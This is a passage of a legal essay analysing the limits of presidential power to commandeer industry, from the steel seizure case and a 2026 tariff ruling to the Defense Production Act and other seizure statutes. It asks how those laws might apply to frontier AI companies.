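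The categories suit judges because they turn a hard question about the Constitution into a more familiar one about what Congress has done. They also let a president without a statute authorizing an action argue that Congress accepted it.

### When silence counts as consent

After Iranian militants took Americans hostage at the U.S. embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million in unpaid work, and a court had attached Iranian property to cover the debt. To free the hostages, Carter agreed in January 1981 to cancel such attachments, end the American lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan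 suspended the lawsuits by executive order the next month.

In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), Rehnquist treated the two parts of the deal separately. IEEPA authorized the president to cancel the attachments and move the assets, so that part fell in Jackson's first category. No statute authorized him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension for three reasons. Congress had passed related laws, including a 1949 law for distributing money from claims settlements. Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799. Congress also had not objected to this deal.

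Lawyers call this argument congressional acquiescence, meaning that Congress accepted a presidential practice by knowing of it and not objecting. Rehnquist took it from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case. Frankfurter had found no long practice of presidents seizing industry, but Rehnquist found one of presidents settling claims, and he relied on it where a president would normally need a statute.

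Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, argued in *The National Security Constitution* (1990) that Rehnquist had inverted the reasoning of the steel case. In 1952 the Court counted it against Truman that Congress had left seizure out of its laws on strikes, but in 1981 it counted laws on foreign claims in the president's favor even though they left out suspending lawsuits. If courts treat silence as consent, Congress has to pass a law to refuse, and the president can veto that law.

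Congress's silence can also be poor evidence that it agreed with the president. In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012), Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison pointed out that members may stay quiet because they belong to the president's party or have little to gain from defending Congress as an institution.

These are good objections to acquiescence in general, but the 1981 decision is fairly easy to defend. The practice was almost two centuries old, it concerned diplomacy, and the claimants got a tribunal in place of their lawsuits. Rehnquist also stressed repeatedly that the decision was narrow. A president who wanted to merge AI labs would have no similar practice to cite, since even Wilson's pooling of the railroads rested on statutes.

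### Two losses and a win

The next big test concerned the military, where a president's own powers are much stronger than they were over steel. In November 2001 President George W. Bush ordered military commissions to try suspected terrorists. One defendant was Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), the Court ruled 5 to 3 that the commissions broke rules Congress had set in the code of military justice. Justice John Paul Stevens cited Jackson in a footnote for the point that a president may not disregard valid limits from Congress, whatever he could have done without them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring, put the commissions in Jackson's third category. Bush then had to ask Congress for new commissions, and it authorized them a few months later, giving him much of what he wanted.

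In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Court ruled 6 to 3 against President Bush's memorandum telling state courts to carry out an International Court of Justice ruling on Mexican prisoners. The treaty behind that ruling did not become domestic law by itself, and Congress had not passed a law to give it that effect. Roberts reasoned that a president who made it binding alone was acting against the implied will of Congress, which again put the case in the third category. The government also cited Dames & Moore to argue that Congress had acquiesced. Roberts limited that case to the settlement of claims and noted that no earlier president had ordered state courts to set aside their own rules in this way.

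The exception is Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports, and the State Department refused to comply. The president was defying a statute, which put the case clearly in the third category, but he won 6 to 3. The Court held that the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone, so Congress could not interfere with it. Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

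The president's win in Zivotofsky is little help to a president who wants to reorganize an American industry. The Court ruled that Congress had no say over the subject in that case, and nobody seriously claims that the same is true of domestic business.

### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court considered how much power the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives a president. President Donald Trump had declared two emergencies under the law, one over illegal drugs and one over trade deficits. In February 2025 he announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

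The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it could not rely on Truman's main argument. The main question was whether Congress had granted the power in 1977 through IEEPA. That law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, but it does not mention tariffs.

The Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize the tariffs. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the main parts. He began with the premise that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot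 tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

Kagan pointed out in a separate opinion that the key provision's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 things a president may do, and that none of the 98 that were not in dispute raises revenue.

Roberts also noted that when Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words like "duty" and usually caps the rate, sets a time limit or requires an investigation first. No president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost fifty years. Frankfurter had reasoned in much the same way from the seizure laws in 1952. A lawyer opposing a seizure under a vaguely worded statute could now cite both opinions.

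Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. His best evidence was from the 1970s. President Richard Nixon had put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under IEEPA's predecessor, which used the same words. In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to "adjust" imports. Congress repeated the predecessor's wording in IEEPA the following year.

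Roberts replied that one limited decision by a specialized appeals court had not settled what the words meant. He added that the law Ford used gave broader discretion and referred to duties elsewhere in its text. The Nixon example is also weaker than it looks, because Nixon cited other laws when he imposed the tariff, and his lawyers turned to the predecessor act only after importers sued.

### A three-way split over major questions

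The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to use the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts read a statute as granting power of vast economic or political significance only if Congress clearly said so. The Court had used the doctrine to stop President Joe Biden from canceling $430 billion in student debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules. It had also blocked a vaccine mandate that covered 84 million people and rested on a law about safe working conditions.

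Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett thought the doctrine applied, with no exception for emergency laws, and that IEEPA did not satisfy it. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh and the justices who joined him accepted the doctrine but thought IEEPA was clear enough to satisfy it. They also thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress often means to give presidents wide discretion there.

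Even the three justices who applied the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress. He reasons that a president can veto any attempt to take back a power that a court has read into a loosely worded statute, so judges should insist on clear wording from the start. Barrett sees it as part of reading words in context, and worries that a stronger rule would lead judges to reject a statute's most natural meaning. Kagan rejected Gorsuch's suggestion that she was all but applying the doctrine herself.

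Kavanaugh listed four factors the Court has considered in these cases: whether the claimed power is new though the statute is old, how earlier administrations read the law, whether the power fits the official's usual job, and whether the wording is obscure. He thought all four favored Trump. Gorsuch thought only the third did, because presidents have long experience with tariffs. An order merging AI companies would probably be weaker under these factors, because no president has that kind of experience with mergers.

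Both sides quoted Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel case. Roberts repeated its warning that emergency powers breed emergencies, and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the one Carter declared over the hostages. He also quoted Jackson's phrase about power slipping through the fingers of Congress. Jackson thought judges could not prevent this, but Roberts treated it as a reason for judges to demand clear language. Kavanaugh relied on a footnote in which Jackson said that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home.

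The steel case did not decide the tariff case, however. Roberts cited it only in the part of his opinion on major questions, which had three votes. He did not need the three categories once the government had given up any claim to inherent power.

Kavanaugh asked why the Court should demand clear words for tariffs when, in Dames & Moore in 1981, it had accepted the "general tenor" of related laws and the silence of Congress. Roberts, this time with a majority, called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and cited its own warnings against wider use. Gorsuch instead argued that the president had some power of his own to settle claims with Iran, so he was not relying on Congress alone. On either reading, the argument that Congress has acquiesced is weaker after 2026.

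### What the ruling means for other emergency laws

The part of the ruling that six justices joined is narrow but useful to anyone challenging a broad emergency order. Under it, a general verb such as "regulate" does not give the president a separate and far-reaching power that Congress normally grants in plain words, and decades in which no president claimed the power are evidence that the law does not grant it. The Court did not say what else IEEPA allows, and it did not address other emergency laws.

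The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies in foreign affairs. By Kavanaugh's count, six of the nine justices would not apply it there, three because they reject the doctrine and three, the dissenters, because they would make an exception. The dissenters strongly support the doctrine in domestic cases, so with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six who would ask for clear authorization from Congress for a domestic order. That should worry a president who hoped to merge American companies under an old, general statute.

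The president's lawyers would argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security, which Kavanaugh's exception covers along with diplomacy. Gorsuch would instead ask whether the president has any constitutional power of his own over the subject. After the steel case, it is hard to see what that power would be for a domestic company.

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies Gorsuch's question to several other laws. Del Terzo argues that export controls on civilian technology, including many AI chips, are fairly vulnerable to legal challenge, because a president has no power of his own to stop a company selling ordinary products abroad. Government review of foreign investment in sensitive companies looks safer because of its link to defense. Del Terzo concedes that Gorsuch's approach may not prevail, and it may well fail, since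 no other justice joined his separate opinion.

A president who loses under one statute can also try another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Trump responded to the ruling by proclaiming new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. The government had earlier told an appeals court that section 122 had no "obvious application" to the trade deficits behind the first tariffs. Unlike the IEEPA tariffs, however, the new ones had a cap and a time limit set by Congress.

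### Eight weeks and a year

The Supreme Court ruled on the steel seizure 55 days after Truman signed the order. It ruled on the tariffs 384 days after Trump announced the first of them, and by then the government had collected them for about a year.

Like the steel companies in 1952, the tariff challengers won in the lower courts. But those courts put their rulings on hold while the government appealed, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the challengers had to argue over which court should hear their cases. One case went through a full appeal before the Supreme Court took it in September 2025, whereas in 1952 the justices did not wait for the appeals court to decide. The Court can still move that fast. In 1981, with a deadline approaching under the hostage agreement, it decided Dames & Moore eight days after hearing argument.

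The Supreme Court gave no instructions about refunds, and Kavanaugh predicted a "mess." The first payments went out around May 11, 2026, nearly three months after the ruling. By the end of July, the government had paid back about $100 billion, including interest, and accepted about $128.7 billion in claims for processing, according to a customs official's court filing reported in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026) put the total owed at $166 billion.

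Later figures are less exact. *Charted* (Baranovsky, 2026) uses Treasury data to show $134 billion in customs refunds from May to September, but the total includes refunds of every kind, and the Treasury does not say how much came from the IEEPA tariffs. The money goes to the businesses that paid the tariffs, though some of it is reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down*.

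The importers won, and most seem to be getting their money back, though many waited more than a year. Illegal tariffs are among the easiest orders to undo, because the government knows what each importer paid and can return it with interest. A refund could not separate merged AI labs, so judges might block a merger order early. The steel case is a mixed precedent for early intervention, since the Court froze wages but left the mills under government control until it ruled.

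### Does the steel ruling restrain presidents?

Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether the steel ruling limits presidents in general or mainly reflects Truman's weakness in 1952. Edward Corwin, then a leading authority on the presidency, attacked the ruling in *The Steel Seizure Case: A Judicial Brick Without Straw* (1953). He thought Justice Black had ignored a long history of presidents acting in emergencies when Congress had not acted. He believed the real protection against an overbearing president had to come from Congress passing laws in good time, not from the courts.

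Neal Devins and Louis Fisher put more weight on politics in *The Steel Seizure Case: One of a Kind?* (2002). Truman's approval rating had fallen to 22 percent in February 1952, the war in Korea was unpopular, and his lawyers had told a judge that his power had no limits. A popular president with better lawyers might have won. Rehnquist, who had worked in Jackson's office during the case, also came to believe that public opinion had influenced the justices.

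Maeva Marcus covered much of the same history in *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977) but thought the ruling had lasting force. She credited it with helping restore the balance between the branches and with reviving the idea that a president is under the law like anyone else. The later cases give her some support. Bush's losses are weak evidence, because he was unpopular by then too. The tariff case is better evidence, since Trump had appointed two of the six justices who ruled against him, Gorsuch and Barrett.

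Edward Swaine raised a different doubt in *The Political Economy of Youngstown* (2010), about the incentives that Jackson's categories create. A president is strongest when Congress has granted him power, so he has good reason to collect broad grants and read them generously, and Congress finds it hard to take them back. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it explains how presidents' power could grow even when they follow the steel ruling.

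No president is known to have seized an industry without a statute since 1952. When U.S. Steel raised prices in 1962, President John F. Kennedy forced the company to back down with public criticism, antitrust investigations and the threat of lost defense contracts, but he did not seize the mills. The government became the main owner of General Motors in 2009 by agreement, using money Congress had authorized the year before. Large strikes have also become rarer, so the steel ruling does not fully explain the lack of seizures. But presidents who want to control private business now tend to look for a statute, as Trump did with tariffs, and the dispute is then about how much the statute allows.

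## The laws that still let a president commandeer industry

A president would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, about ten weeks after North Korea invaded the South. Trump named it in September 2026 when he argued that the government already had the power to rein in threats from AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts were less sure, because nobody had ever tested Cold War laws against frontier AI models. A few other laws let the government take over a plant, which no surviving part of the DPA expressly allows.

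### What Congress passed in 1950 and what it dropped

The original DPA had seven titles. It let the president direct production, requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and restrict consumer and real estate credit. In 1953, as the Korean War wound down, Congress renewed only three titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The requisition power in Title II lapsed, along with the powers over prices, labor disputes and credit.

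Title II covered equipment and supplies needed for national defense, and the materials and facilities needed to make or run them. Before taking any of these, the president had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that the government had tried every other way to get the property on fair terms. The government then had to pay just compensation. Title II would easily have covered AI chips, and might have covered a copy of a lab's model weights.

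The lapse of Title II affects how a court might read the surviving titles. If officials used one of them to take ownership of a company's chips, the company could argue that Congress had put that power in a different title and let it expire. This argument is limited because Congress dropped four titles at once without explaining its view of each, but it is still a reasonable objection to reading a requisition power into language about priorities and allocation.

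### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

The DPA's main power to compel companies is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The president may require that contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order" if he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." To assure that priority, he may "require acceptance and performance" of such contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks national defense requires. The section excludes contracts of employment, so a president could not use a priority order to make a researcher work for the government.

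The section applies even without a war or a declared emergency. Its reach depends on the definition of national defense, which Congress has broadened over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The definition now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. The Defense Department routinely uses such orders, including for software. The government still pays, and the company may not charge it more than it charges other customers. For an AI company, a priority order could mean handling the government's requests first when computing power is short. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, treats this power as well established.

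A compelled contract goes further, because a company must accept government business it doesn't want. Allocation goes further still, because the government can decide how the whole supply of a product is divided among users. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the coronavirus pandemic it redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

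Commerce Department regulations describe three types of allocation order. One requires a company to reserve capacity for defense orders that have not yet arrived. Another limits how much of a material or service a company may use. The third, called a directive, requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions, which can include stopping or reducing production. The act's definition of facilities covers most buildings other than homes, farms and places of worship, so the government could try to reserve part of a data center or limit how much of it is used to train a particular model.

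The president must make two findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and there must be no other way to meet defense needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. The report presents these as conditions on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on civilian distribution, so an ordinary priority order does not need them.

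The allocation power has the broadest wording and the least history. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents had barely used it since the Korean War. He described the wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." A president's lawyers could use it to justify a lot, but few court rulings define its limits.

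### Information and voluntary agreements

Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when it needs them to administer the DPA. The Biden administration used this power in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. The title does not require a company to change what it builds or whom it sells to.

Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate at the government's invitation without the usual risk of an antitrust suit. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials then meet with the companies to work out an agreement. Before it takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement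 lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

A company sued under the antitrust laws can use the agreement as a defense if it proves that it followed the rules and kept to the agreement's terms. The defense does not cover a company that used the agreement to break the antitrust laws. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let competing suppliers of protective equipment and other medical goods coordinate during the pandemic.

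In a June 11, 2026, memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, Trump made a finding that matches the opening condition of the voluntary agreement section almost word for word. He was therefore probably preparing to bring weapons makers together. The war with Iran had run down American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

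Many other recent announcements about the DPA concern Title III, which provides loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA programs since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion more for fiscal year 2027. These sums show that presidents of both parties like the DPA, but they are poor evidence that a president can force an unwilling company to do something new, because Title III recipients want the money.

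### Penalties and grounds for refusal

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The general federal law on fines can raise the maximum for a company to $200,000, or to twice what it gained from the offense. Even that is small for a frontier AI lab. Prison would probably worry its executives more. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would risk heavy contempt fines, as the mine workers' union did in 1946.

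Companies also have a reason to comply with a DPA order before challenging it. Section 707 of the act protects a company from damages for anything that results from following the order, such as a late delivery to another customer, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Rozenshtein, citing the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, expects an AI company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order.

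A company does not have to accept every priority order. The Commerce Department's rules, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), let it refuse in these cases:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
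- The buyer makes the item itself and is not the federal government.
- Filling the order would violate another order or rule issued under the DPA or a related law.

The exception for items a company makes for its own use could help a lab that keeps its strongest model for internal research. It would help much less with a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations. All these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," and an administration can change them without Congress because they come from a regulation.

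### Existing products or new ones?

The biggest dispute about Title I is whether the government can make a company produce something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can, but Baker argues that if Congress wanted to require contracts for products a company does not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

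The agencies' best support in the text is that the president may impose a contract on any person he finds "capable" of performing it, since a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. The agencies can also point to March 2020, when Trump ordered the use of the DPA to make General Motors accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. GM was a carmaker, but it had already arranged to build ventilators with a company that designed them, and it did not challenge the order in court. The order is therefore evidence that a president has read the act broadly, but it doesn't establish that a judge would agree with that reading.

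Other words in the same sentence support Baker's narrower reading. The president may compel a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which suggests that the president can reorder a company's work but perhaps not choose a new line of business for it. Congress was more explicit in the 1916 factory law, which also covered plants that owners could convert to military work. The Commerce Department's rule about items "not supplied" also fits the narrower reading.

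Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine favors the narrower reading. He concedes that the DPA is openly meant to direct the economy, so a company could not win just by pointing out that an order is coercive. But he thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. The tariff ruling supports this view.

With AI models, it is often unclear what counts as a new product. In a February 2026 article, written after Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, Rozenshtein compares two demands the government might make.

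In the first, the government wants the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that it is asking for an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities are unchanged, and that the allocation power lets it set "conditions." The company would reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody. Bullock thinks neither side has an easy case. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government.

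In the second, the government wants the company to retrain the model and remove safeguards from the weights. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would readily accept that argument.

He compares the retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in the powers of courts, while the DPA expressly allows some compulsion. An AI company could also argue that its training choices are speech and that forcing it to retrain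 a model violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

Baker seems to have the better reading for a product that a company would have to develop from scratch, but the outcome is much less certain for an existing model on new terms. A company might also give in before any court rules. Baker has pointed out that simply having a power like this can give the government enough leverage to get results through consultation.

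### The expiry date: December 11, 2026

Most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law set that date, replacing the earlier one of September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 in August, the House cleared it 370 to 48 on September 1, and it became law the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

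It was the third short extension in less than a year. The act had lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but only until January 30, 2026, and a defense law passed in December 2025 then extended it to September 30, 2026. By early December 2026, Congress was not known to have passed a longer renewal.

The main proposal to renew the DPA is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, which would extend it until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This may constrain presidents less than it seems to, since they declare national emergencies themselves.

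House members also tried to renew or change the DPA through other legislation. In June 2026, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama proposed extending it to 2031 without other changes (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Another June proposal (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have limited government control of the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. Neither proposal had become law by September, when Congress instead extended the DPA by ten weeks.

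Parts of the act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire. They cover voluntary agreements, protection for companies that follow DPA orders, the review of foreign investment, and a ban on using the act to impose wage or price controls without Congress's approval. A president could therefore still sponsor cooperation among AI companies after December 11, but could not issue new allocation orders to them.

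During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts. The main exception was that they could arguably still place orders under contracts that already had a rating. The military may also have been able to use two older laws. The DPA had lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, about a week before the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush authorized officials to issue compulsory orders under those two laws. Both are still in force, and both allow the government to seize a plant.

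### Two laws for seizing plants

One of these laws is 50 U.S.C. 3816, the current version of section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which Truman considered using against the steel companies. It lets the president place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" when he decides that national security requires their prompt delivery. Congress must have authorized the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it even if it has not agreed on a price with the government.

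If the company refuses or fails to do so, the president may take immediate possession of any of its plants, mines or other facilities and operate them to produce what the government needs. The government must pay "fair and just compensation" for the goods and as rent for the property. Willful refusal is also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Unlike the 1943 act, the law sets no time limit on the government's possession.

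This is the strongest surviving seizure law for peacetime, because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. No president is known to have completed a seizure under it. Truman came closest in June 1952, when his administration began placing direct orders for steel. A company can avoid seizure by filling the order.

The law would be hard to apply to an AI lab. Unlike the DPA, it does not mention services, and most customers use an AI model as a service over the internet. A court might count a copy of the weights as an article, but no court has ruled on that. If a lab rented its computing power from a cloud provider, the provider's data centers might not count as facilities "of such person," meaning the company that refused the order.

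The other law descends from section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. It is now in title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and for many years it was section 2538. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent." The president may order from a company products of a type it usually makes or can make. If the company refuses, the president may take a plant equipped to make arms or other necessary military supplies, or one that officials think the company could readily convert to make them. The government must pay a fair and just rental, and a person who disobeys can go to prison for up to three years.

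Congress did address new products in this law, which covers what a company is "capable of" making and plants it could convert. But a president can use it only during a war or when one is imminent. The clearest seizures under this law came in 1918 and included the Mosler Safe Company and Federal Enameling plants. The separate 1916 provision on transportation systems is also still in title 10, but it would be of little use against a software company.

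### Communications networks

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 succeeded Wilson's wartime power over the telephone and telegraph. For wire communications, the president must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States." He may then close a wire facility, remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control the facility. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress reserved the right to end it earlier by a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. However, the Supreme Court has treated bypassing the president in this way as unconstitutional since 1983.

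The rules for radio are looser. The president may close or take over a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency." In either case the owner gets just compensation. An owner who thinks the government's figure is too low can accept 75 percent and sue for the rest, as under the 1918 resolution. President Roosevelt used section 606 during the Second World War, when the government shut down amateur radio and took over some other stations.

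The act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. A president might argue that this covers the internet connections of a data center. That argument is much harder to make for the chips inside, which process information rather than just carry it. A court that followed the tariff ruling would want clearer wording before treating AI training as wire communication.

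### Foreign property

IEEPA, the emergency law at issue in the tariff case, requires the president to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Blocking freezes the property, but the owner keeps title. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner, but only by a resolution the president can veto.

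Since 2001, IEEPA has also let the president confiscate property, making the government its owner, when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or a foreign country or its nationals have attacked it. He may take only the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that he decides took part in or supported the hostilities or attacks. In March 2003 President George W. Bush used this power to confiscate about $1.7 billion in Iraqi government assets held in the United States. IEEPA does not provide compensation for confiscated or frozen property.

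These terms make IEEPA a poor way to take control of an American AI lab. The government could freeze a hostile foreign investor's shares or restrict the lab's dealings with that investor. But it would have to stretch the law to argue that a foreign shareholder's stake gives the president power over everything the lab owns.

The table lists the main terms of each law. The last column gives known uses of compulsion, except in the row on voluntary agreements.

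| Law | Trigger | What the government may do | Duration | What it owes | Last known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | President thinks it necessary for national defense | Require priority or acceptance of contracts; allocate materials, services and facilities | Expires December 11, 2026, unless renewed | Regular price for goods; no set payment for allocation | Priority orders are routine |
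| DPA, voluntary agreements | Finding of a possible direct threat to national defense | Invite competitors to cooperate | Power is permanent; each agreement lasts up to five years | No payment; companies get an antitrust defense | Finding made in June 2026 |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | Seize and run its plants, mines or other facilities | No limit stated | Fair and just rental | Backup for priority orders in 1991; no known seizure |
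| Title 10 factory law | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Seize and run a plant that makes or could make military supplies | Tied to the war or threat; no return date | Fair and just rental | Seizures in 1918; backup for priority orders in 1991 |
| Communications Act, section 606 (wire) | Proclaimed state or threat of war | Close, use or control wire facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | Just compensation | Second World War |
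| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat; hostilities or an attack for confiscation | Freeze or regulate foreign property; confiscate an enemy's | One year at a time for emergencies; confiscation is permanent | No compensation specified | In regular use; confiscation in 2003 |

### Would the war with Iran be enough?

None of the laws in the table expressly requires a declaration of war by Congress. IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, does require one, and it dates the beginning of a war from that declaration. Congress last declared war in 1942, and it does not appear to have declared war on Iran, where American and Israeli forces began fighting on February 28, 2026.

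The fighting is a good but uncertain basis for using the title 10 factory law, because courts have not given "time of war" a single meaning. In 1968, the highest military appeals court ruled that the Vietnam War, which Congress never declared, counted as a time of war for prosecuting a soldier who had left without permission. In 1970, it ruled that the same words did not allow a court-martial to try a civilian contractor, because that required Congress to have declared war. Seizing a civilian's factory is arguably closer to the second case.

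Truman's railroad seizure of August 1950 is a weaker precedent than it looks for using a "time of war" law in an undeclared war, because the Second World War was not yet legally over. The United States did not end its state of war with Germany until October 1951, and the peace treaty with Japan took effect in April 1952. Truman therefore did not need the fighting in Korea to count as a "time of war."

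The factory law's wording on imminent war would help a president more because it does not require a declaration of war. While American forces were fighting Iran, a judge would probably have been reluctant to say that no war was imminent. Once fighting stops, the president would need evidence that it was about to resume or that another war was close.

The president himself makes the proclamation that section 606 requires, and the conflict with Iran would be a plausible reason for one while the fighting or a real threat of it continues. The hostilities would also meet IEEPA's condition for confiscation, but only against Iran and others who took part in or supported the fighting. For a president who wanted to take over an American AI company, the war would add little to what 50 U.S.C. 3816 already allows in peacetime, except that the factory law is clearer about products a company does not yet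 make.

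## Federal pressure on AI companies, 2023 to December 2026

The federal government first used the Defense Production Act on AI companies to demand information. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government if they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and share its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

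In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalized the rule. No company seems to have challenged the order in court. A company could have argued that the reports went beyond what officials needed to administer the DPA, since the Biden administration mainly wanted to know whether the models were dangerous. But the reports cost very little compared with training such a model, so companies had little reason to sue.

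### Anthropic's two limits

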